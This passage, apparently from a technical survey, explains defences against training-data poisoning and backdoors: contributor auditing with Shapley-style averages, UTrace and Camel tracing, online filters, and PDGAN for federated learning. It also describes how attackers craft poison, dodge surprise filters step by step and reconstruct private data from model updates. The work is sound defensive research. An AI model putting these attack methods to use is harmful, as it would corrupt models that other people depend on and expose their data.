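Another approach is to measure a contributor's effect when their data is combined with that of many different groups of other contributors. Each account in the example looks harmless only because the other is always present. If the trainer builds many training sets from random selections of contributors, some will contain one account without the other.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, call the resulting measure the average marginal effect. For a contributor (or a single example) *n*, it is

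average marginal effect of *n* = E[U(S + *n*) − U(S)]

Here S is a random selection of the other contributors, U(S) is the score of a model trained on their data, and E is the average over all selections. To draw S, the trainer picks a probability *p* at random, for example from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and includes each of the other contributors with that probability.

In the "invoice" example, suppose every selection includes the honest messages. Adding the first account lowers accuracy by ten points if the second is absent and has no effect if the second is present. With *p* = 0.5, the second account is absent half the time, so the average effect is −5 points. The second account gets the same score, so the audit can now detect both.

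If *p* is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, the measure equals the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. If there are *m* colluders, any one of whom could do all the damage alone, they share the blame equally. Each scores −10/*m* points here, or −1 point if there are ten. Averaging therefore keeps colluders from hiding completely, but a large enough group can still bring each member's score close enough to zero to be lost in random variation.

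The range of subset sizes matters because nobody knows in advance how large a subset must be for an attack to work. Lin and colleagues poisoned 50 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and trained networks on random subsets. Dropping up to half of the data made no difference to the attack. The poisoned images affected the result only in subsets with between about 10% and 50% of the data, so comparisons near the full size would have shown no effect.

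This is the basis of their criticism of RONI, which they describe as measuring the leave-one-out effect on subsets of the data. They object that it needs too many training runs and does not specify how to choose the subsets. The first objection is clearly right. The second is also fair. RONI's designers drew their subsets at random, but they used one fixed size per experiment and gave no rule for finding a size at which a given attack would show up.

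Calculating the average directly would take even more training than RONI. Lin and colleagues reduce the cost by using each trained model to learn about all the contributors at once:

1. Train a few hundred or a few thousand models on random selections of contributors, and record who was in each selection.
2. Score every model.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts a model's score from the list of contributors. A contributor's entry is proportional to 1/*p* if it was included and to −1/(1 − *p*) if it was left out, which makes its coefficient proportional to its average marginal effect.
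4. Use a form of regression called LASSO, which sets most coefficients to zero.

LASSO works here if only a few contributors have an effect. If *k* of *N* do, the number of models needed grows in proportion to *k* × log *N*, so doubling the number of honest contributors increases it only slightly. To limit false accusations, the researchers also give each contributor a decoy, a random column in the regression that had no influence on training. They accuse only contributors whose coefficients stand out clearly from those of the decoys.

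They tested this on data from several kinds of source. In the table, precision is the share of accused sources that were malicious. The numbers of models are calculated from the paper's formula and settings.

| Data | Sources | Malicious sources | Models trained | Precision | True detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, by user | 3,578 | 10 | about 1,900 | 100% | 79% |
| Photographs, by web address | 5,025 | 5 | about 740 | 100% | 78% |
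| Product reviews, by user | 1,000 | 11 | about 2,600 | 99% | 97% |

The method made almost no false accusations, but it required a lot of computation. For the product reviews, it trained more models than a plain leave-one-out test of all 1,000 sources would have needed. For the reviews and photographs, the researchers saved time by adjusting an existing model to each subset instead of training from scratch.

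In these tests, the researchers already had an input that the attack caused the model to misclassify, and they scored each model by its confidence in the wrong label. They were therefore investigating an attack that had come to light. The method can also score models by accuracy, but an audit based on overall accuracy would have had a much weaker signal, particularly for backdoors.

Grouping helps here as well. In another test, the researchers divided about 300,000 reviewers into 300 groups by time, looked for harmful groups, then searched those groups for individual malicious reviewers. With about 1,600 models, they found 60% of the malicious reviewers with almost no false accusations. Without grouping, they found none using the same number of models.

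### Auditing data that nobody can see

Secure multi-party computation lets organizations such as hospitals and banks train a model together without showing each other their data. Each party splits its data into pieces that look random on their own, and the computers calculate with the pieces and reveal only the final result. This protects honest parties' secrets, but it also hides poisoned examples, since nobody can look at the training data.

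*Cerebro* (Zheng, Deng et al., 2021) describes a platform for such joint training, meant for up to some tens of parties. In one example, competing banks want a shared model for detecting money laundering. The parties can set conditions for releasing the result. A bank might insist that the joint model be more accurate than its own. The paper states that the platform can't guarantee protection against maliciously constructed data, because the cryptography ensures only that the computation is correct for whatever data the parties enter.

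Stronger security can take much more computing time. A faster protocol protects the data as long as everyone follows the rules, even if some try to learn secrets from the messages they receive. In the researchers' tests, it was between 61 and 3,300 times faster than a protocol that also withstands parties who break the rules. Any audit that retrains the model under encryption spends this computing time again on each retraining.

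*A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (Liao, Li and Nadkarni, 2024) describes two ways of auditing the parties in Cerebro. The first, cross-validation, is a leave-one-out accuracy audit. The parties retrain the model without each party's data in turn and suspect a party if the model improves significantly without it. This basic test needs only one retraining per party, so the survey overstates the work involved when it calls the method impractical because the number of retrainings grows factorially. The number grows exponentially when the parties want to rule out collusion, since ten parties can form 1,023 different groups.

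The second is a commitment scheme, which doesn't score anything. Before training, each party publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint of its data. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the data, but the party can't later produce different data that match it. If the finished model misbehaves, the parties resubmit their data and the system checks them against the fingerprints. A match proves only that a party resubmitted the data it committed to, so an auditor still has to work out whether those data are poisoned.

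Liao and colleagues point out that a guilty party can claim to have lost its data, and the others can't recover it from the fingerprint. Checking is also slow, taking 4.5 days to verify 27,000 records one by one, or about 14 seconds per record. Committing to records in batches cut this to 2.23 hours, but then the records must stay in the same order, or the check flags unaltered data as altered.

### Tracing an error back to a contributor

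The remaining methods are used after someone reports a suspicious mistake, to find the contributor responsible. One is Camel, which Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues presented in *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning* (2022). As Rose and colleagues describe it, Camel makes a copy of the finished model for each contributor and trains it a little further to remove the effect of that contributor's data. If this corrects the mistake, the contributor becomes a suspect. Camel avoids full retraining, but it is still a leave-one-out test, and it measures the model's loss on one input instead of its accuracy on an audit set.

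UTrace, the method that Rose and colleagues propose, compares gradients, as influence functions do, and does not measure accuracy at all. If the gradients of a training example and the reported mistake point in the same direction, a training step that fits the example also pushes the model towards the mistake. For a training example *z* and a reported mistake *q*, the score is

score(*z*, *q*) = sum over checkpoints *t* of η_t × cos(∇L_t(*z*), ∇L_t(*q*))

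The checkpoints are the moments during training when the system saves the model. L_t is the loss of the model saved at checkpoint *t*, and η_t is the learning rate, the size of the training steps at that moment. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

A contributor's score is the average score of its *k* highest-scoring examples, with *k* = 32 for CIFAR-10. Averaging over all the contributor's data would hide a few poisoned examples among thousands of harmless ones. To save storage, the system keeps only the gradients of the last layer or two and compresses each to a short list of numbers. These stored gradients let it investigate a mistake even after the contributors have left or deleted their data.

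UTrace handles collusion better because it doesn't estimate what would happen without a contributor. For a given saved model, an example gets the same score whether it is the only copy or one of a hundred, so accomplices can't make each other look harmless by duplicating their poisoned examples.

Rose and colleagues tested UTrace on CIFAR-10 with ten contributors, of whom one to four were malicious. They set the cut-off so that it would accuse about one in 1,000 honest contributors when the model made an ordinary mistake. The table gives the detection rates for UTrace and for the forgetting method that Camel uses.

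| Attack | UTrace, one malicious | Forgetting, one malicious | UTrace, four malicious | Forgetting, four malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (backdoor with changed labels) | 99.8% | 100% | 95.5% | 100% |
| BadNets with random labels mixed in | 99.5% | 22.1% | 95.3% | 0% |
| Subpopulation (errors on a group of similar images) | 72.2% | 92.1% | 24.0% | 1.6% |
| Witches' Brew (error on one image, labels unchanged) | 50.0% | 25.0% | 0% | 0% |
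| Sleeper Agent (backdoor, labels unchanged) | 35.3% | 79.4% | 0.2% | 9.4% |

The forgetting method identified every contributor to the ordinary BadNets attack, even when four worked together. The theorem about colluders applies to exact retraining, and Rose and colleagues argue that approximate forgetting is less vulnerable to collusion. But the method also wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of honest contributors in that attack, compared with at most 0.02% for UTrace. It failed when the attacker added random labels to weaken the signal it relies on.

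Neither method was reliable against attacks that leave the labels unchanged and alter the images only slightly. UTrace was much better at ranking contributors by suspicion than at flagging attackers with an automatic cut-off. For Witches' Brew, it ranked a malicious contributor first in every trial, even with four malicious contributors, where its detection rate was zero. An investigator who checked the top-ranked contributor would therefore have found an attacker that the cut-off missed.

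Preparing for such investigations can take weeks or months, though it only has to be done once. With the faster security protocol, preparation for CIFAR-10 took UTrace 374 hours and Camel 696 hours. With protection against parties who break the rules, it took 1,372 and 2,734 hours, or about 57 and 114 days. Under this stronger protocol, UTrace then traced one mistake in 187 to 217 seconds on a local network and in about six hours over a simulated long-distance connection. Camel took 27 seconds and 73 minutes, respectively.

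UTrace also depends on honest reports. A user could report a made-up mistake to incriminate a competitor, and Rose and colleagues suggest preventing this with cryptographic commitments such as those in *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024). The contributors in their tests all had similar mixtures of classes, so they haven't tested how often UTrace would wrongly flag an honest contributor whose data are unusual. A hospital that supplied most of the scans of a rare disease might well have the gradients closest to any mistake involving that disease.

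## Screening examples as they arrive (Collinge and colleagues)

Audits based on retraining require a fixed dataset and time to train on it repeatedly. In online learning, the system updates the model continually as examples arrive. A fraud detector might learn from each transaction once and then discard it. The auditor has to judge each example before the next update and may have no stored data to retrain on.

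Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019) propose two defences for this setting in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*. One rejects an example if the current model assigns its label a very low probability. The other combines a model that learns quickly with one that learns slowly, and relies mainly on the slow one during an attack.

### How an attacker chooses poison for a stream

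The models in the paper learn by stochastic gradient descent, which changes the parameters slightly after each example or small batch:

new parameters = old parameters − η × ∇L(example)

As before, η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The attacker looks for the example that would most increase the model's loss on some target data if the model made a single update on it. The target data can be a broad sample, for an indiscriminate attack, or examples from particular classes, for a targeted one.

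This is an easier problem than poisoning a fixed training set, where the attacker has to work out how each possible example would affect the result of the whole training run. In the online version, the attacker only considers the example's effect on the next update. The attacker keeps the label fixed and adjusts the example's features step by step in the direction that increases the loss on the target data.

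A poisoned example designed for one state of the model may have little effect if honest examples have changed the parameters by the time it arrives. Collinge and colleagues therefore design each poisoned example against a copy of the model that has trained on a random sample of honest data and the earlier poisoned examples. They assume that the attacker has the defender's training data, which is the worst case for the defender.

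### Rejecting surprising examples

For an arriving example *x* with the stated label *y*, the first defence is to reject the example if

probability that the current model gives to *y* for the input *x* < β

Here β is the cut-off, a number below 1. If the system rejects the example, the parameters stay as they were.

RONI inspired this rule, but the rule uses a low model probability for an example's stated label as a stand-in for measuring the example's effect on accuracy. It needs no retraining or audit set. The test adds almost no computation, because the system has to calculate the probability anyway to update the model.

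The following invented examples show the rule at work in a model that recognises the ten digits, with β = 0.1.

| Arriving image | Stated label | Probability of that label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 9 | 9 | 0.97 | Accept |
| An untidy 9 that the model takes for a 4 | 9 | 0.30 | Accept |
| A clear 6 that an attacker has mislabelled | 9 | 0.02 | Reject |
| A 7 with a crossbar, rare in earlier data | 7 | 0.06 | Reject |
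| A 6 that an attacker has altered to resemble a 9 | 9 | 0.17 | Accept |

The model can still learn from some of its mistakes, such as the untidy 9. But the rule wrongly rejects the honest 7 and wrongly accepts the altered 6.

### Surprise and actual impact

The link between surprise and impact is easy to see in logistic regression, the type of model that Collinge and colleagues tested. With the usual loss function, an example changes the weights of its stated class by

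η × (1 − *p*) × *x*

where *p* is the probability of the stated label. For inputs of the same size, the clear 9 in the table moves these weights by only 3% of the maximum possible amount, while the mislabelled 6 would move them by 98%. Surprising examples therefore change the model most.

However, a cut-off of 0.1 still lets through examples that move the weights by up to 90% of the maximum, so the rule does little to limit the size of an update. It mainly restricts which labels an attacker can attach to which images.

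Surprise also doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. Training on the 7 with a crossbar would help the model recognise other such 7s. An audit set containing some of them could reveal the benefit, but the surprise rule treats the image the same way as the mislabelled 6.

Influence functions can estimate the direction of the effect. For a single small update, the approximate change in the loss on an audit set is

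change in audit loss ≈ −η × ∇L(audit set)ᵀ ∇L(example)

A positive score predicts harm. On an audit set with ordinary 6s and 9s, the mislabelled 6 would probably get a positive score, and the crossed 7 would probably score near or below zero. A defence from 2021 applies influence functions to online learning and combines them with a conventional filter, which rejects examples far from the rest of the training data. This approach is closer to RONI than the surprise rule is, but calculating influence on an audit set again requires trustworthy examples.

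### Choosing the cut-off

Collinge and colleagues point out that a low β lets in more poisoned examples, while a high β makes it harder for the model to adapt to legitimate changes in the data. At β = 0.5, the model would almost never train on an example it currently gets wrong, because a label with a probability above 0.5 is already the model's top prediction.

The right cut-off also depends on the number of classes. A model that has learned nothing might give each of ten digits a probability of 0.1, which is the cut-off in the example. With 100 classes it would give each one 0.01, so the same rule would reject every example and the model would never start learning. This is one reason Collinge and colleagues apply the rule only once the model is fairly stable.

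In some applications, the most surprising examples are the ones worth learning from. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies malware classifiers that soon become outdated because both malware and ordinary software change. Its simulated defender looks for the new files that differ most from the training data, has people check them and adds them to the next training set. A high β would tend to exclude such files. But seeking them out is risky, because an attacker can submit unusual but harmless files that carry a backdoor trigger. The files' labels are correct, so a quick manual check would not expose the attack.

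### The test on sixes and nines

Collinge and colleagues tested the rejection rule on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The model trained online in batches of 32 images. For part of the run, 10% of the examples, or about three in each batch, were poison designed to make the model confuse 6s and 9s.

Without a defence, the error rate between the two digits rose from 12% to 25%. With β = 0.1, the rule prevented the increase, and it didn't reduce the model's accuracy when there was no attack.

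The attack had much less effect on the overall error rate. Sixes and nines make up roughly a fifth of the digits, so 13 percentage points more errors on them would add at most about 2.6 points overall. An audit based only on overall accuracy could easily miss the attack. The surprise rule tests each example against its own label, so it doesn't depend on a large change in overall accuracy.

The paper reports only the model's error rates, not how many poisoned and honest examples the rule rejected. The unchanged accuracy suggests that any false rejections did little harm on MNIST. But the experiment did not include honest changes in the data, such as a new style of handwriting, so it did not test the main drawback of setting β too high.

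### Combining a fast and a slow learner

The second defence doesn't reject any examples. Two models train on the same stream, one with a high learning rate and the other with a low one. The fast model adapts well to honest change but also absorbs poison quickly. The slow model resists a short attack because it hardly changes. The system combines their outputs:

combined output = λ × fast model's output + (1 − λ) × slow model's output

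The weight λ is a number between 0 and 1, and the system updates it by gradient descent on an audit set:

new λ = old λ − α × (rate at which the audit loss changes with λ)

Here α sets the size of the steps. If relying more on the fast model would increase the audit loss, λ falls.

Suppose that during an attack, the fast model assigns a probability of 0.2 to the correct label of an audit image, while the slow model assigns it 0.8. With λ = 0.92, the combined probability is 0.92 × 0.2 + 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.25. If the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, its slope with respect to λ is about 2.4. With α = 0.01, one update on this image would lower λ from 0.92 to about 0.90. Once λ reaches 0.08, the combined probability is 0.75.

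This defence is a form of accuracy audit, since it scores models on labelled examples. But it uses the loss instead of a count of mistakes, so even a small audit set can reveal gradual changes in the models' confidence. It also has no cut-off and does not identify who supplied the poison. The fast model keeps training on the poison and must recover from it when the attack stops.

In the second MNIST experiment, the learning rates were 0.1 and 0.0001. The models trained on 10,000 examples before an indiscriminate attack began, in which 17% of the examples were poison. The audit set had 200 clean examples. Collinge and colleagues kept λ between 0.08 and 0.92 so that it wouldn't get stuck near 0 or 1, where updates can become very small.

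Before the attack, λ was 0.92. It gradually fell to 0.08 as the poison arrived, which reduced the attack's effect on the combined model, and returned to 0.92 after the fast model recovered.

The slow model protects the system only for a limited time. For the same gradient, one update moves the fast model as far as 1,000 updates move the slow one, so a long enough attack can shift both. The slow model also has to be accurate before the attack begins. With batches of 32, one pass over 10,000 examples gives about 313 updates, which is very little training at such a low rate. Collinge and colleagues don't say how many passes they used to train the slow model.

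### Keeping the audit set clean

Collinge and colleagues mention that the most recent training examples could serve as the audit set for λ. These would reflect legitimate changes in the data but could include poison. A fast model that had learned the poison would do well on those examples, so λ might stay high during an attack. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) describes the same problem for models that learn a series of tasks.

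A separate clean set avoids this problem but can become outdated, like RONI's audit set of older mail. Suppose people started writing 7s with a crossbar and the clean set had none. The slow model might score better on that set because it had not adapted to the change, and the system would then rely on the slow model when the fast one was more useful. The operator therefore needs a steady supply of new examples from a trusted source.

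Clean examples can be hard to guarantee. *SAGE* (2026) reviews defences that compare training data with verified examples, and finds that they assume between 100 and 10,000 verified examples. A single poisoned image among 100 made one such detector perform worse than random guessing. That detector works differently from the combination of fast and slow models, so the result doesn't apply directly, but it shows how much a defence can depend on a few trusted examples.

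### Other filters for online learning

The two MNIST experiments are a limited test, and Collinge and colleagues call their results preliminary. Both used a logistic regression model that had already learned the task. The attacker did not adjust the poison to get past either defence. The experiments also used different attacks and proportions of poison, so they don't show which defence is better.

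A broader analysis of online defences appeared in the same year. Wang et al. (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, study four defences that don't use the current model's predictions:

- a norm filter, which rejects inputs with very large values
- a centroid filter, which rejects inputs too far from the average input of their stated class
- a Slab filter, which measures that distance only along the direction from one class's average to the other's
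- a labelling oracle, which prevents the attacker from supplying false labels

Collinge and colleagues ask how quickly an attacker could steer a model to a chosen set of parameters despite each defence. The norm filter was the weakest, and each poisoned example can remove at least a fixed share of the remaining distance to the attacker's goal when it is used. If that share were 10%, 44 examples would cover 99% of the distance. The Slab filter was the strongest in their experiments and could block attacks even with a cut-off loose enough to keep 70% to 80% of honest examples.

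This part of the analysis concerns an attacker who wants to damage the final model. Wang and Chaudhuri call this attacker "semi-online" in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018), and distinguish it from a "fully-online" attacker, who wants the model to make mistakes throughout the stream.

How well a fully-online attack works depends on how quickly honest data can repair the damage. Wang et al. prove this with two artificial tasks in which the attacker can add one poisoned example for every ten honest ones. In the first task, the input is either 1 or −1, and every honest example contains all the information the model needs. The attacker can cause mistakes on at most 10% of the honest examples.

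In the second task, the input has 10,000 features, and each honest example gives information about only one of them. The attacker can almost certainly cause mistakes on at least half of the first million honest examples. Each feature occurs only about 100 times in them, so the model has few chances to correct the poison's effect on that feature.

Wang et al. also tested the three filters on streams with 10% poison, using medical data, images and film reviews. The error rate was usually lowest when the filter rejected 10% or 30% of the honest examples. Stricter filters removed too much useful data, and looser ones let the poison take effect too quickly.

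### Poisoned initial data

The centroid and Slab filters need initial data to calculate the average of each class. Wang et al. also designed attacks for cases where the attacker can poison that data.

Suppose 900 honest examples of a class have an average value of 10 for some feature, and a filter accepts values within 5 of the average. If the attacker adds 100 examples with a value of 40 to the initial data, the average rises to 13. The filter now accepts values from 8 to 18 instead of 5 to 15, so it lets in later poisoned examples with a value of 17 and rejects honest examples with a value of 6.

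The surprise rule has a similar weakness, because it tests new examples against a model trained on the earlier ones. If the initial data contain many 6s labelled as 9s, more of them won't count as surprising. And if the model assigns a probability above 90% to the label 9 for a certain kind of 6, the correct label must have a probability below 10%. With β = 0.1, the rule would then reject every correctly labelled 6 of that kind, even though those examples could repair the model.

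### Attackers who avoid surprise

An attacker without access to the initial data may be able to get past the surprise rule by starting with examples that are only mildly surprising. For example, a simplified model that distinguishes only 6s from 9s, with a learning rate of 0.1, might give a clear 6 a 2% probability of being a 9 and a clear 9 a 98% probability. An image blended from 70% of that 6 and 30% of that 9 would get about 17%, so the rule would accept it with the label 9.

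Each such example also makes the model slightly more likely to mistake the clear 6 for a 9. If the two images are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, the probability of this mistake reaches 10% after about 35 examples. The attacker can then send clear 6s labelled as 9s, and the rule will accept them. This calculation leaves out the 6s that honest contributors send in the meantime, which partly reverse the change in the model and might slow or stop the attack. Collinge and colleagues expected their rule to push attackers towards more subtle and persistent methods, but they didn't test any.

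Lupu and Muñoz-González later helped to test such methods in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied models that predict numbers instead of classes and train on a fixed set of data. Several defences for these models reject examples with large errors or an unusually large effect on training. Attackers could get past them by keeping their examples close to honest data. In some tests, the defended model did worse than an undefended one because the filter rejected honest examples and kept the poisoned ones.

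Error-based rejection also tends to fail when a lot of the data is poisoned. The poisoned examples pull the model towards them until honest examples have errors at least as large as theirs. In one artificial example, this happened when poison made up about 24% of the data, even though the defender knew exactly how many examples to reject.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose an alternative, BayesClean, which compares each example's error with the model's uncertainty about its prediction. It needs no trusted data and no estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. It did better than most other defences when more than 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned, although neural networks were harder to protect. Another method, which looks for the examples that most influence the error on a small trusted set, also did well on most of the data sets. This result supports measuring impact directly when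 a trusted set is available.

Surprise has also been a poor guide to which examples are poisoned when fine-tuning language models. In one test in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), removing the half of the training data with the highest loss eliminated only 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as random deletion would have. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested other ways of screening individual examples. Most of the filters found no poison, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 is perfect.

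### Limiting damage without identifying the poison

An attacker who can watch an online model may change tactics after every update. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate an upper limit on the long-run average damage such an attacker can do. They assume a known share of the stream is poison and no example can be more extreme than a set bound. Within those limits, the attacker can see everything and choose any strategy.

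For linear classifiers, the limit on the damage depends on the learning rate and regularisation, which shrinks the parameters a little at each update so that the effects of old examples fade. Bose and colleagues choose these settings to balance ordinary errors against the worst-case damage. They tested the method on image data with 1% to 5% poison, and none of the attacks they tried exceeded the calculated limit. Poorly chosen settings left the model much more vulnerable. The method gives a guarantee that the surprise rule lacks, but so far it covers only simple models.

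Such a guarantee may be impossible if the attacker can imitate legitimate changes in the data. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study models that learn from a sequence of data sets, called tasks, and limit how far each task can move the parameters. They prove that if the attacker can shift the data in a constant share of the tasks, in some cases no method of this type can guarantee that the model will converge on the right answer. The defender can't statistically distinguish the poison from a legitimate change.

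Even a very large update is ambiguous, because a poisoned task may be pushing a good model off course, or an honest task may be correcting a model that earlier poison has damaged. Hu and Duan compare two successive updates in a way that cancels out the influence of earlier tasks, which can reveal an attack in either of the last two. The proof that the model will still converge assumes a fixed limit on the number of poisoned tasks, however long training continues.

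## Testing each participant's model on reconstructed data (Zhao and colleagues)

In federated learning, the server receives trained models but no training examples. To measure a model's accuracy, it needs labelled data from somewhere else.

One option is for the server to collect its own data. Abad, Picek and colleagues (2021), in *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning*, describe a defence based on RONI in which the server trains a model on a clean dataset and rejects any participant's model that is less accurate. The dataset has to be varied, or the server will reject honest participants' models. In another defence, Baffle, some of the participants test the updates on their own data and report the results. This keeps the data with the participants, but a malicious participant can report false results.

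PDGAN, short for "poisoning defense generative adversarial network", has the server reconstruct examples that resemble the participants' training data and then test each participant's model on them. Zhao, Chen and colleagues presented the method in a conference paper, *PDGAN* (2019). Five of the six authors also worked on *Detecting and mitigating poisoning attacks in federated learning using generative adversarial networks* (2022), a journal paper that applies the same idea to networks of sensors and other small devices. Other papers cite the work as Zhao et al. or sometimes Ying et al., after its first author, Ying Zhao. This account is based on the abstracts of the two papers and on later descriptions.

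### How a GAN produces realistic examples

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an example, such as an image. The discriminator takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Training alternates between them:

1. The generator produces a batch of images from random numbers.
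2. The discriminator trains on these and on a batch of real images, so that its output moves towards 1 for the real ones and 0 for the generated ones.
3. The generator trains while the discriminator stays fixed. Its parameters change in the direction that raises the discriminator's output on generated images.
4. The cycle repeats with new random numbers.

Both networks train on the same quantity, which the discriminator's training increases and the generator's training reduces:

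average of log D(*x*) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(*z*))) over random inputs

Here G(*z*) is the image that the generator makes from the random numbers *z*, and D is the discriminator's output. The quantity is about −0.21 if the discriminator gives every real image 0.9 and every generated image 0.1, and about −1.39 if it gives every image 0.5.

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

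D(*x*) = frequency of *x* among real images ÷ (frequency among real images + frequency among generated images)

The discriminator outputs 0.75 for an image that is three times as common among the real images as among the generated ones. The generator can therefore improve its result by producing more images of that kind. If the two frequencies become equal everywhere, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every image and provides no further correction. Training is then complete, and the generator can produce new examples without the discriminator.

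In practice, training often does not reach this point. A generator may produce only a few convincing kinds of image, for example handwritten 1s and 7s but no 8s. An audit set made by such a generator would not test how well a participant's model recognises an 8. Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Federated Generative Models*, report that many researchers have moved from GANs to diffusion models, another type of generator, because GANs are hard to train stably.

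Step 2 is a problem for a federated server because it requires real images. To address this, PDGAN extracts information about such images from the participants' updates.

### How model updates reveal training data

In a simple case, anyone who sees a model update can calculate exactly the data that produced it. Suppose a participant trains a logistic regression model for one step on one image *x* of a 7. As before, the weights for the class 7, one per pixel, change by η × (1 − *p*) × *x*. This class also has one extra number, called the bias, which changes by η × (1 − *p*). Dividing the change in the weights by the change in the bias gives *x*.

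For example, if the bias rises by 0.08 and the weights for three of the pixels rise by 0, 0.04 and 0.072, the brightness of those pixels must have been 0, 0.5 and 0.9. The server has both the parameters it sent and those it got back, so it could recover the whole image this way.

Recovering images from real updates is harder because a participant usually trains for many steps on hundreds of images. The same division would then give at best a blurred mixture of them. But the trained model still contains information about what each class looks like, since it gives high probabilities to images that resemble the class. An attacker can use the model as a discriminator and train a generator to produce images that the model assigns to the chosen class with high probability.

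Hitaj and colleagues published an attack of this kind in 2017, in which an ordinary participant tries to see a class of images that only other participants hold. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) explains that the attacker trains a generator alongside the shared model and also trains the shared model on generated images with false labels. The false labels force the victim's next updates to separate the real images more sharply from the generated ones, which gives the generator more to learn from. The generated images keep improving as long as the shared model does.

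*Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) lists three limitations of this attack. It requires a change to the shared model's design, its influence on training can fade after many rounds, and it produces imitations of the victim's data, not exact copies.

A server is better placed than a participant to reconstruct other people's data because, in the basic protocol, it sees every individual update, while participants see only the shared model. Wang, Song and colleagues used this access in a 2019 attack that trains a GAN on the server to reconstruct a particular participant's data. The attack does not interfere with training, so participants cannot notice it. PDGAN builds on these attacks but uses the generated images to check the participants' models.

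### One round of the audit

A round with PDGAN begins like any other round of federated learning. The audit starts once the participants have returned their models:

1. The server trains the generator with the help of the updates and produces a set of examples.
2. Each example receives a label.
3. The server runs every participant's model on the examples and calculates its accuracy.
4. The server treats any participant whose accuracy is below a preset cut-off as an attacker and leaves that participant's parameters out of this round.
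5. The server averages the remaining models to get the next shared model.

The last two steps would stop the attack in the earlier example, where the smallest of three clients moved a parameter's average from 0.44 to 5.42. If that client's model fails the audit, the server averages the other two values, 0.4 and 0.5, with weights of 300 and 600. The result is 0.47, close to the value without an attack.

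This audit scores the participant's own model, so unlike RONI it needs no retraining for each contribution. With 100 participants and 200 generated images, the server runs 20,000 classifications per round, which takes little compute for a small network. Training the generator probably takes much more. Abad and colleagues point out that the data distribution drifts from round to round, so a defence that uses a GAN has to keep training the GAN.

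The following invented results are for 200 generated digits, 20 of each class, and a cut-off of 80%.

| Participant | Correct answers | Accuracy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with plenty of data | 188 | 94% | Keep |
| Honest, with little data | 166 | 83% | Keep |
| Honest, with almost no 3s or 8s | 152 | 76% | Drop |
| Attacker who trains on random labels | 22 | 11% | Drop |
| Attacker who labels every 1 as a 7 | 169 | 84.5% | Keep |

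The audit easily catches the attacker whose model is useless. It also excludes an honest participant with uneven data and keeps an attacker whose model fails on only one class. Raising the cut-off to 85% would catch that attacker but also exclude the honest participant with little data.

### Labels, cut-offs and timing

The audit depends on accurate labels. An ordinary generator produces images without labels, and the server can't ask people to label a new set in every round. It could label each image with the shared model's prediction or with the most common prediction among the participants' models. If seven out of ten models classify an image as a 4 and three as a 9, the second method would label it a 4.

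Both rules work only if most of the system is uncompromised. If earlier poisoning has made the shared model classify 1s as 7s, it will mislabel the generated 1s, and honest participants' models will score lower for classifying them correctly. In a vote, six colluding attackers out of ten participants could decide the labels and get the honest participants removed.

Labelling mistakes also lower honest participants' scores. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, and an honest model that is right 95% of the time scores about 86%. The operator has to set the cut-off low enough to allow for this, which makes it easier for attackers to pass.

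With a preset cut-off, the operator must also decide when to start auditing. Early in training, even honest participants' models make many mistakes, so a cut-off of 80% might reject everybody. The generated examples are also likely to be poor then, because the updates come from models that have learned little about the classes. The operator could wait until the shared model is reasonably accurate, but an attacker's updates would then go unaudited in the first rounds. *FedGuard* (2023), a later defence that also tests on generated data, lists protection from the first round as an advantage.

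Dropping participants for one round at a time limits the harm of a false rejection, because an honest participant who fails by bad luck can contribute again in the next round. An attacker can also try again. If the audit has an independent 10% chance of missing a particular attacker in each round, the chance that at least one poisoned model gets through in 30 rounds is 96%. One success may be enough, since Abad and colleagues describe attacks in which a single malicious client poisons the shared model in a single round. Later honest updates might repair the damage from a weaker attack.

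### The tests on digits and clothing

Zhao and colleagues tested their defence on MNIST, the handwritten digits that Collinge and colleagues also used, and on Fashion-MNIST, which has small grey images of clothing in ten classes. In the conference abstract, they report that PDGAN can defend against poisoning on both datasets. In the journal paper, they report that the attack damages an undefended model and that the audit can detect the attack and reduce its effect. Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro list federated averaging as the training method in both papers and about 100 clients in the journal version.

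The abstracts give no true detection rates or false rejection rates, so they support only the general conclusion that the method can work on these two datasets. Both datasets are relatively easy to generate because the images are only 28 by 28 pixels, have no colour and show one centred object, and the ten classes are about equally common. Much of the data that federated learning was designed for is harder to generate. For example, a sentence typed on a phone is a sequence of separate words, so a generator can't improve it through small adjustments the way it can improve an image.

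Abad and colleagues found that researchers had used GAN-based defences only against model poisoning. They call for tests against other attacks and on uneven data, where GANs tend to produce worse examples. Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro note that none of the papers they reviewed on poisoning and similar attacks considered data in tables, such as bank or hospital records. They also see the number of clients as an open problem, since most studies used few clients.

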